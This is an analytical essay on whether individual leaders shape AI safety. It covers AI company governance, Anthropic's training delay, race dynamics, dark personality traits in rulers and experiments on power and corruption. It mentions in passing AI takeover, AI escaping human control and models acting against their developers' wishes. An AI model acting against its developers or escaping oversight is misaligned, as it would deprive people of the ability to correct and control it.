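Companies do not always suffer when they lose a founder. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx studied companies whose investors had replaced the founder. These companies did worse than others, but investors may mainly replace founders when a company is already doing badly. They therefore used changes in 14 American states' laws on whether executives may leave to join a competitor, which made outside replacements easier or harder to find. By this comparison, replacing the founder improved performance. Investors can choose which founders to replace and when, whereas death can remove any founder at any time.

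### What carries over to AI companies

Leading AI companies grow fast and employ highly educated people, and founders still run several of them. Bennedsen and colleagues found significant effects in companies with the first two features, and large ones in family firms and firms without boards, where power is concentrated. Bertrand and Schoar also expected a manager's style to matter more where boards and other controls are weak. Founder control should therefore make the leader matter more at an AI company, because the founder can ignore objections and the board cannot easily choose someone with a different style. Bennedsen and colleagues' hospital study supports this only partly, because the large effect in firms without boards may come from having nobody to take over when the boss is ill.

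Founders may also keep their influence as a company grows. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* finds that more employees leave after a founder departs, and that the effect is stronger in older and larger startups. At a company that depends on a few hundred researchers whom rivals would hire, the risk of such departures would give a founder considerable power over colleagues who disagree.

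Competition should reduce the effect of who runs a company. A company that strays far from what customers and investors want will lose them, whoever is in charge. This is a theoretical argument, and none of these studies tests it directly. The pressure also varies by decision. A rival's new model may make it very hard to delay a release but leave a chief executive free to decide how much to spend on safety research.

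The companies in the best-designed studies are also very different from the leading AI companies. Most of the Norwegian startups had only a few employees. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier draft of the hospital study, gives average sales of about $25 million for its companies. The American companies in the other studies are closer in size to the leading AI companies, but most had professional managers whose boards could dismiss them.

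No study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI company's head on safety. There are few leading companies, their heads rarely change, and safety has no agreed measure comparable to return on assets. Research on how heads affect companies' choices is probably a better guide than research on how they affect profits, because one person can order a company to hold back a model, much as one person can order it to buy a competitor. But Bertrand and Schoar and their critics disagree most about the research on choices.

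## Who makes the large decisions about AI, and how free are they?

One person can order an AI company to hold back a model, but others may be able to reverse the order or dismiss that person. The freedom of a company's head depends on the decision and on who controls the company. Governments can also limit what companies do, and only governments can agree on international rules.

| Decision | Who makes it in a company | Which government offices can affect it |
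|---|---|---|
| When to train a new model | Chief executive and heads of research | US president and Commerce Department, through limits on chip exports |
| What to release | Chief executive, sometimes subject to a safety committee | China's internet regulator, before release; European Commission, after release |
| How much to spend on safety | Chief executive, within a budget the board oversees | Legislatures, if they set minimum standards |
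| Whether AI may build its successor | Chief executive and heads of research | Legislatures, if they set limits |
| Whether countries cooperate | Nobody, though companies can lobby | US president, Chinese leader, British prime minister, European Commission and EU governments |

Most heads of government need other people's agreement to do much about AI. An American president can restrict chip exports without asking Congress, but needs Congress to pass a law and two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A British prime minister with a majority in parliament can usually pass laws. However, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, can't stop a company releasing them. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a dangerous model within the European Union, but not its training or use elsewhere.

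Xi Jinping faces fewer formal obstacles, because no Chinese court or legislature can block a decision by the Communist Party's leadership. Below him, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews AI services before companies offer them to the public, and the commerce ministry controls technology exports. If the studies of economic growth are a guide, a leader's character should matter most where constraints are so few. But American companies build most of the leading models, so Xi doesn't control the most advanced work.

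Heads of government can do some things alone. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a hotline doesn't need a vote in Congress.

### Who controls the companies?

Elon Musk probably has the most formal freedom of any company head. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, went public in June 2026. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that Musk would be SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and holds roughly 60% of its votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can't outvote either man, so they can't replace the directors without his consent.

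Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has much less formal power. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule Hassabis. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's votes, so they have a strong say over who sits on the board.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the arrangement that the company set out in its stock market filing of 26 October 2026. A single special share gives the seven founders a joint 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, however much stock the company issues or the founders give away. Special shares are common among technology companies, and 15 of the 31 that joined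 the American stock market in 2025 had more than one class. The trust is more unusual. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic but elect a majority of its directors, which is four out of seven according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

Dario Amodei therefore has less formal power than Musk. All seven founders are still in the group, so he needs at least three others to agree before it can vote as a bloc. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The board can also dismiss him, and the trustees choose most of the board.

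But the trustees have no direct control over what Anthropic builds. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They could replace directors who allowed a dangerous release, but they couldn't forbid the release themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to leave the decision on a dangerous release to the board. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

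The balance will shift as the founders leave. Their special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. The character of the trustees, who now play little part in ordinary decisions, could then matter much more.

A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI but can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI confirmed this in an agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. Under the company's safety rules, an internal group assesses each new model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

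The foundation's independence depends on its directors. Only two of the 11 don't also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI also dissolved four safety-focused teams over roughly two years, according to the campaign page. Executives can usually make such decisions without asking a board, so a committee with power over releases may have little influence on the safety work done before a release.

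### Could a board remove a chief executive?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman with immediate effect, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. At the time, the board of the original non-profit had full legal control of the company, and investors had no vote.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed the board to change its mind. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

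OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last, because it had little power without the staff. Emmett Shear, whom the directors had named interim chief executive, had publicly favoured slowing AI development, and OpenAI might have become more cautious under him. But if most of the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, they would probably have gone on building similar models there.

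A board may still be able to stop a company on safety grounds. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. The directors also told employees very little about what he was supposed to have done, so employees had little reason to take their side. A board that could show its staff evidence of deception, or of a dangerous model, might fare better.

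More testimony about Altman's candour came in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered no. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't show whether Murati's account is accurate.

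The safety committee's power to stop a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because employees are less likely to revolt over a late product than over the loss of their chief executive. But a committee that held back a very valuable model would face pressure from much the same people who brought Altman back.

### How much difference does a six-week delay make?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. He explained that Anthropic had decided these models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's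 September call for a slowdown.

Lifland estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is this low because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Researchers could keep working with the models they already had, and would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them.

A much simpler calculation than Lifland's shows how this works. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a proportion g, and it arrives d days late. In those d days, researchers using the old model get through work that would have taken d/(1 + g) days with the new one. They fall behind by the difference, which is

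d × g/(1 + g)

If a new model makes research 5% faster, a 42-day delay sets Anthropic back 2 days. The loss is about 3 days if the model makes research 8% faster, and 21 days if it doubles the speed. Anthropic would lose the full 42 days only if all research stopped. These speeds are invented, but they show that the direct effect of a delay depends heavily on how much each new model helps to build the next.

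Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Because the wait applies to every generation of models, it should delay progress by more than postponing a single training run would. Lifland estimates that maintaining this policy throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126.

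In September Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) scathingly compares the 14-day promise to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

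Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by releasing its next product six weeks late. The decision could cost Anthropic a lot of money but make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

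One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was a real sacrifice, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. In that case almost any chief executive would have waited, so who led the company would have made almost no difference. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle.

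If the delay was real, the estimate of two to three days still leaves out most of what Amodei said the delay was for. Better security makes it less likely that someone steals the finished model and immediately catches up, and better alignment makes the model less likely to act against its developers' wishes. Both reduce the danger without changing when capabilities arrive.

The delay could also influence rivals and lawmakers. Suppose it raised by five percentage points the chance of a law requiring every American company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Five percent of two months is an expected delay of three days, as much as the direct effect of the original delay. Nobody knows how much the chance of a law would really change, and the indirect effect could be harmful. A less careful rival might use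 the gap to take the lead, or lawmakers might decide that voluntary steps were enough.

It is also hard to say how much of the decision was due to Amodei personally. The other six founders built the company around the same aims, so one of them might well have ordered the same delay, though a chief executive hired from outside to raise profits might not have.

### Does competition make the decisions?

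People who doubt that individual leaders matter can point to leaders who call the AI race dangerous but stay in it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman told *Fortune* the same week that AI might escape human control and that companies should pace its development. But Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry adopting them. On Mowshowitz's similar reading, Anthropic's stock market filing commits the company to little slowing on its own and warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to develop AI that improves itself.

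A leader who worries about AI can decide to keep developing it without being a hypocrite, as an example from another commenter on StanislavKrym's post shows. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if their own company develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. If stopping hands the lead to a rival, it reduces the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The heads of rival companies can make the same calculation, so all of them may race for the sake of safety, although they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

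If this is how the race works, putting a more cautious person in charge of one company would change very little, because that person would face the same numbers. Anyone who refuses to take part can leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, but the companies can hire someone else. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose that gives two more examples. Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that developed modern AI, and to show AI to the public only once they had solved the big problems, but he now runs part of a company in a commercial race. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who concluded that once people knew how to build an atomic bomb, the United States would lose to Nazi Germany unless it built or controlled the bomb.

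The argument is strong, but it holds only if a leader who slows down must do so alone. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. A leader who cared only about safety would then slow down if sure that the others would too, because 90% is better than 80%. A leader who also wanted the profits from being first might agree to slow down and then cheat. The leaders in this case lack trust in each other, and their integrity matters a great deal, especially if nobody can check whether they are keeping the agreement.

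In 2026, several leaders seemed to want such an agreement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for an agreement. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments made in September by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Altman also suggested that the leading companies were talking about acting together.

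One leader's decision may also make it easier for others to follow. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the same access as employees. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same autumn, advocated similar steps across the industry. Both examples call for caution, since Amodei is describing his own company's influence and the accord's proposals may have originated independently.

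The calls for a slowdown are also weaker evidence for the importance of individuals than they seem. One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and the heads of other companies could see this too. When several people with very different careers change their position within a few months, the most likely cause is something that affected all of them.

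A company that tries to set an example can also do harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes other companies to race as well by trying to stay ahead so that it can set safety standards. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but believes that the company has reduced the overall risk. They disagree about the effect of founding Anthropic at all, which could be large even if replacing one of its founders today would change little.

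Even under competition, a chief executive is fairly free to make choices that cause little delay, such as guarding a model against theft, admitting inspectors or supporting a law that would also bind rivals. Musk and Zuckerberg could also accept larger losses than Altman or Hassabis without losing their jobs, although customers and researchers could still leave them for a faster company.

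## Are powerful people worse than others, and does power make them so?

A company head whom nobody can dismiss can be much more or much less careful than investors would like. Which is more likely depends partly on who reaches such positions and how the position changes them. If powerful people do behave worse than others, the reason may be that power tends to corrupt, as the historian Lord Acton wrote, or that bad people are better at getting power.

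### Four dark traits

Psychologists who study harmful personalities focus on four traits, often called the dark tetrad. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, with little concern for whether it is right. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

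Each trait is a matter of degree. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture. A psychopath is therefore someone who scores above a cutoff that psychologists have set on a continuous scale. Palmen (2021) cites estimates in *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* that 0.6% to 1.2% of people score above it. Researchers believe that most of them are not violent criminals.

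People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, but some combinations are more dangerous in a leader. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, which is where researchers have found many of their subjects. Althaus and Baumann worry more about people who are cruel and manipulative but have good self-control, because they can hide what they are like for a long time. Palmen also hypothesizes, based on earlier research, that self-control distinguishes psychopathic leaders from psychopathic prisoners, but she has not tested this.

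### An argument about malevolent rulers

Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they have at least some of the four traits to a very high degree. Their argument has four steps:

1. Malevolent people often want power badly, and some of them get it.
2. Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed these traits and were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities in history.
3. Advanced technology could allow such a ruler to do harm that nobody could ever undo.
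4. It is therefore worth a lot of effort to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions.

The third step of the argument could come true in several ways. A reckless person in charge of an AI project might ignore warning signs, which would make AI takeover more likely. A dictator with obedient AI might gain control of the whole world and avoid death by copying their own mind into a computer. The argument doesn't require most powerful people to be malevolent, because even a small chance of one such ruler is serious if the harm would be permanent.

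The third step has no historical test, because no ruler has had such technology. Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war between great powers, is fairly weak. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile of the problem, says that very little work has been done on it. The claims about who gets power and what those people have done with it are easier to examine.

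### Diagnosing dictators

The case that the worst rulers were malevolent depends mostly on biographies. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said Hitler had the film shown again and again.

Some of these sources are doubtful. Speer spent decades after the war presenting himself as less guilty than other leading Nazis, so he had a reason to make Hitler look monstrous. Much of the evidence about Mao's sadism comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China consider one-sided. Hindsight adds another bias. A biographer who knows that a ruler killed millions will look for signs of cruelty in his childhood, and may overlook the same signs in a ruler who did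 little harm. Althaus and Baumann raise this problem themselves.

Diagnosing rulers from their actions can also become circular. If we call Stalin a psychopath because he had so many people killed, we can't then use psychopathy to explain the killings. We would need evidence of his personality from before he had power, and comparable evidence about rulers who turned out well. The impressions of people who met such rulers are not much help. Harry Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, and Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, though politicians may express trust for diplomatic reasons.

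Political collapse and ideology could also explain the atrocities. Collapse gives violent people an opportunity, and ideology can lead fairly ordinary people to take part in mass murder. Althaus and Baumann accept that extreme ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than the personalities of individual leaders. But they argue that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This is a good comparison because all three men led the same party in the same country.

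Khrushchev's career also supports the opposite view. As a party boss in Moscow and Ukraine in the late 1930s, he took part in Stalin's purges, but after Stalin's death he helped free many of the prisoners. His character had probably not changed much, but while Stalin was alive, he could have been killed for refusing to take part.

### Who rises?

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined results from 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak negative correlation with being an effective leader, and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers and attending to their needs. Newspapers have reported that one chief executive in five is a psychopath. In Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths*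 (2018), Crede says there is no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

Even a weak correlation between psychopathic tendencies and whatever gets people promoted can matter if a single bad leader is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the correlation is about 0.1, which psychologists usually call weak, that both follow a bell curve, and that we count the top 1% of the population as psychopaths. If one person in ten becomes a manager, about 1.5% of managers will be psychopaths. Among the 1 in 10,000 people who rise highest, the figure will be about 2.6%. Nearly everyone at the top is still not a psychopath, but a group of 20 such people has a 41% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for 20 people picked at random.

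The relationship could be weaker or stronger at the very top, because these studies are about leadership in organisations, not about how people become dictators. Where rivals for power kill each other, anyone reluctant to kill is at a serious disadvantage, so selection for ruthlessness may be much stronger.

Other dark traits don't have the same relationship with leadership. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders because they tend to be extraverted. Overall, narcissism was unrelated to how effective leaders were, though moderately narcissistic leaders seemed to be the most effective. Machiavellianism may even be a disadvantage. In *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019), leaders were on average less Machiavellian and more agreeable than other people, but after controlling for the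 overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who became a leader.

Psychopathy may help people rise mainly because it includes boldness, which makes someone socially confident and calm in danger. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* measured boldness separately from meanness and lack of restraint. People who described themselves as bold later reported better performance and less burnout. Subordinates tended to describe bold managers as less abusive, and mean or unrestrained ones as more abusive. Boldness without cruelty is close to what we have called stability. Landay and Harms suggest that leaders with very weak psychopathic tendencies may be too timid to make hard decisions.

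High scores on the whole trait are still a bad sign. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people and found that those higher in psychopathy or Machiavellianism did their jobs somewhat worse. In *No Regard for Those Who Need It*, supervisors' psychopathy scores had a correlation of 0.24 with how self-serving their subordinates thought them, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 6% of the variation in those perceptions.

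### Bold presidents

American presidents are closer to the kind of leader that matters here. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues used personality ratings by historical experts to estimate psychopathic traits in the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. Presidents who scored high on fearless dominance (roughly, boldness) did better in historians' rankings, particularly for persuasiveness and handling crises. Presidents who scored high on impulsive and antisocial traits did not rank clearly better or worse, but were more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to tolerate unethical behaviour by subordinates.

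Ashley Watts, Lilienfeld and others then studied narcissism in the same presidents. Grandiose narcissism, the self-confident and attention-seeking kind, was associated with higher rankings and more legislation, but also with impeachment resolutions and unethical conduct. Presidents were more narcissistic in this sense than the general population. Althaus and Baumann also cite a study by Maryann Gallagher and Susan Allen, which found that presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

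Like the grades for Europe's monarchs, these personality ratings came from people who knew how things had turned out, so Franklin Roosevelt may have been rated bold partly because he won a war. The sample is also too small to distinguish correlations below about 0.3 from chance. And as with the Southern presidents' victories, a high ranking doesn't show that the risks a president took were sensible.

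### Paying yourself at other people's expense

Studies of people who already have power can't easily separate what power did to them from what they were like before. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving power to students at random. In the first experiment, 162 leaders decided how to share real money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to make the shares more equal, or gain 50 points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points at a total cost to the followers of 180.

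In one experiment, leaders with more options or more followers were more likely to choose a selfish option. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues) repeated the design with 149 leaders and found that extra options made leaders more selfish but extra followers did not.

| Followers | Options | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues |
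|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The finding about options therefore looks fairly solid, but the one about followers does not. Even in the first experiment, the number of followers may have mattered for a reason largely unrelated to power. A selfish leader with one follower took 60 points from that person, while a selfish leader with three took only 20 from each, which may have felt less cruel.

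The second experiment tested whether leaders would break their own rules. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, gave each one follower and three options, and had them make five decisions in each of three stages. They randomly selected 72 of the leaders to receive two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third.

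Among leaders who had originally rejected the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who had gained power. Power made a large difference, but more than half of the leaders with little power also chose the selfish option at least once. The estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds hardly changed across the three stages for leaders with little power (14%, 13% and 15%), but rose for those who gained power (20%, 25% and 39%).

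Students who scored higher on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start of the experiment, but their selfishness grew about as much as other students' when they gained power. If the increase was the same, honest leaders would still end up less selfish. The experiment may also have been too small to detect whether honesty partly protects leaders from the effects of power. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

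### Did power change them?

Bendahan and colleagues explain selfish choices with a simple model. In slightly simplified notation, a leader's satisfaction is

U = L + lx − c × max(x − n, 0)

where L is what the leader starts with, x is how far the leader goes in taking from others, l is the gain from each extra step, n is the most that people consider acceptable, and c is the guilt caused by each step beyond n. Up to n, the leader gains without any guilt. Beyond n, another step is worth taking only if l is larger than c. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power reduces c, so powerful people feel less guilt about the same act.

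This model assumes that guilt grows in proportion to how much a leader takes, so a leader who turned down 50 points should also turn down 150, unless power had reduced the guilt. But guilt may instead be the same however much the leader takes. If breaking a rule always feels as bad as losing 100 points, a leader would refuse to break it for 50 points but agree to for 150, without having changed.

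The choices in Giurge and colleagues' experiment fit this second explanation better. When leaders had three options, 25% chose the selfish one. When they had a fourth, very selfish option, 22% chose it and 29% chose the original selfish one. Most of the increase in selfish choices came from the new option, which suggests that a larger temptation matters at least as much as any loss of conscience.

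Giurge and colleagues found some evidence that power changes how people think. Before dividing the money, leaders answered questions about unrelated moral problems, such as whether a doctor should give a dying patient a fatal dose of painkillers. Leaders with three followers scored nearly 7 points lower on principled reasoning than those with one, and the average score was 39. But leaders with more followers weren't more selfish overall, and the evidence that worse reasoning led to selfish choices depended on which statistical model the researchers used.

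### Findings that did not hold up

Psychologists have often studied power by asking people to remember a time when they had it. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who did this became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. When asked to draw a letter E on their own foreheads, they were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. A large replication project found no evidence of this effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a page in a public record of replications. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reported mixed results, with a combined estimate compatible with no effect.

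Several related findings have also failed or shrunk:

- A well-known study reported that people of higher social class behave less ethically, for instance when driving. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated its two field studies with larger samples and found no sign of this.
- *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* tested 295 people, compared with 113 in the original. Power did not make people more inclined to act, and its effects on stereotyping were much smaller than before.
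- FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* records a 2025 replication of a study of empathic concern, which found no significant difference between 136 people in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one.

Bendahan and colleagues cited the first two claims, about other people's viewpoints and social class, among their reasons for expecting power to corrupt. Their experiment doesn't depend on those claims, because it gave people real control over real money.

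The failed replications are also weaker evidence against the idea that power corrupts than they look. Remembering power is different from having it, and in two studies reported in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual methods didn't make people feel more powerful. A method that fails to create a feeling of power can't be used to test what power does. Lammers et al. argue that the memory exercise works only when people find such a memory easy to recall. That may be true, but researchers who offer this explanation after a failed replication should have to use it to predict the next result.

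### Do rulers get worse over time?

Laboratory experiments that give people power for an hour are a poor guide to the effects of ruling a country for twenty years. The economic historians Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that growth tends to be lower and inflation higher the longer a ruler has been in office, particularly in dictatorships. Mao's record seems to fit this pattern. He had governed China for about nine years when he launched the Great Leap Forward, which caused a huge famine, and for nearly seventeen when he started the Cultural Revolution.

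Long-serving rulers could look worse than new ones even if power changed none of them. Suppose that half of all new rulers are ruthless and half are decent, and that 5% of the ruthless ones and 10% of the decent ones leave office each year. After 20 years, about three-quarters of those still in power will be ruthless. To rule this out, researchers need to follow the same rulers over time instead of comparing long-serving rulers with new ones.

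Even then, a decline could have several causes. The ruler may be getting old or ill, and after many years may have appointed nearly all his advisers. In 1959 Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and other officials learned to keep quiet. Mao's later decisions may have been worse partly because fewer people dared to tell him the truth. A long-serving ruler has usually also removed some of the people who could have stopped him, so his conduct may get worse because he has more discretion.

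### Selection, change and pressure

Powerful people may behave badly because unscrupulous people are more likely to reach the top (selection), because power makes people less scrupulous (change), or because keeping power requires bad behaviour (pressure). In the model of the selfish leader, selection means that people with little guilt (a low c) win power, and change means that c falls once they have it. Under pressure, c stays the same but the stakes (l) grow, since a dictator who loses office may go to prison or die. These explanations are hard to tell apart because in each case l ends up larger than c and the leader does the same terrible thing.

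The idea that worse people are more likely to gain power has reasonable but modest support in ordinary organisations, and the effect may be much stronger where people win power by violence. The experiments show that many ordinary people act selfishly when they have the opportunity, although the leaders in these experiments had no rivals and could not lose their positions. The evidence that power has a lasting effect on people's character is the weakest, because much of it came from studies that did not replicate. Mead et al. (2018) suggest that power corrupts some people, especially those with high testosterone, by making them more narcissistic, but this would be a lasting change only if it remained after they lost power.

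Close elections could help to separate the three explanations. Researchers would measure the candidates' honesty and callousness before the vote, then follow both the narrow winners and the narrow losers:

- If candidates of both kinds already scored worse than similar people who never ran, selection would be part of the answer.
- If winners became worse than losers while in office, selection couldn't explain the difference, because chance had decided who won.
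- If the winners went back to behaving like the losers after leaving office, the cause was probably the pressures or opportunities of the job. If they stayed worse, power had probably changed them.

Researchers could study the effect of pressure by comparing leaders who can retire safely with leaders who expect their successors to jail them. The comparison would also help test the claim that a ruler whose power was completely secure would behave better. But leaders who expect jail have often committed crimes already, so researchers would need cases where the danger came from events outside the leaders' control, such as a change in the law or a coup in a neighbouring country. Persuading politicians to take personality tests before an election would be even harder, and the ones researchers most want to study would have the strongest reasons to refuse or lie.

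## How well can judgment, stability and integrity be measured?

Even if politicians agreed to take personality tests, the results would be useful only if they predicted how people behave in office. A test's validity is the correlation between people's scores and the later behaviour it is meant to predict. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict that behaviour, and a validity of 1 means they predict it perfectly. Many of the better tests employers use have a validity of about 0.3.

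### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so differences in test scores account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. That sounds nearly worthless, but such a test can still improve decisions. Suppose that scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and that an employer always hires the higher-scoring of two applicants. The chance that this applicant is also the better worker is

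1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the validity and the arcsine is in radians. With r = 0.3 the employer picks the better worker 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. With ten applicants to choose from, the top scorer will on average perform 0.46 standard deviations better than a typical applicant, which is enough to beat about two-thirds of them.

The same test is a poor predictor of how any one person will perform. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, still has a 26% chance of being a below-average worker. A company that hires thousands of people can rely on the test to improve its hiring overall, but a country choosing one president gets only slightly better odds of choosing well.

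### Interviews and ability tests

For years, employers relied on validity estimates that the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of these were too high, because researchers had adjusted them wrongly.

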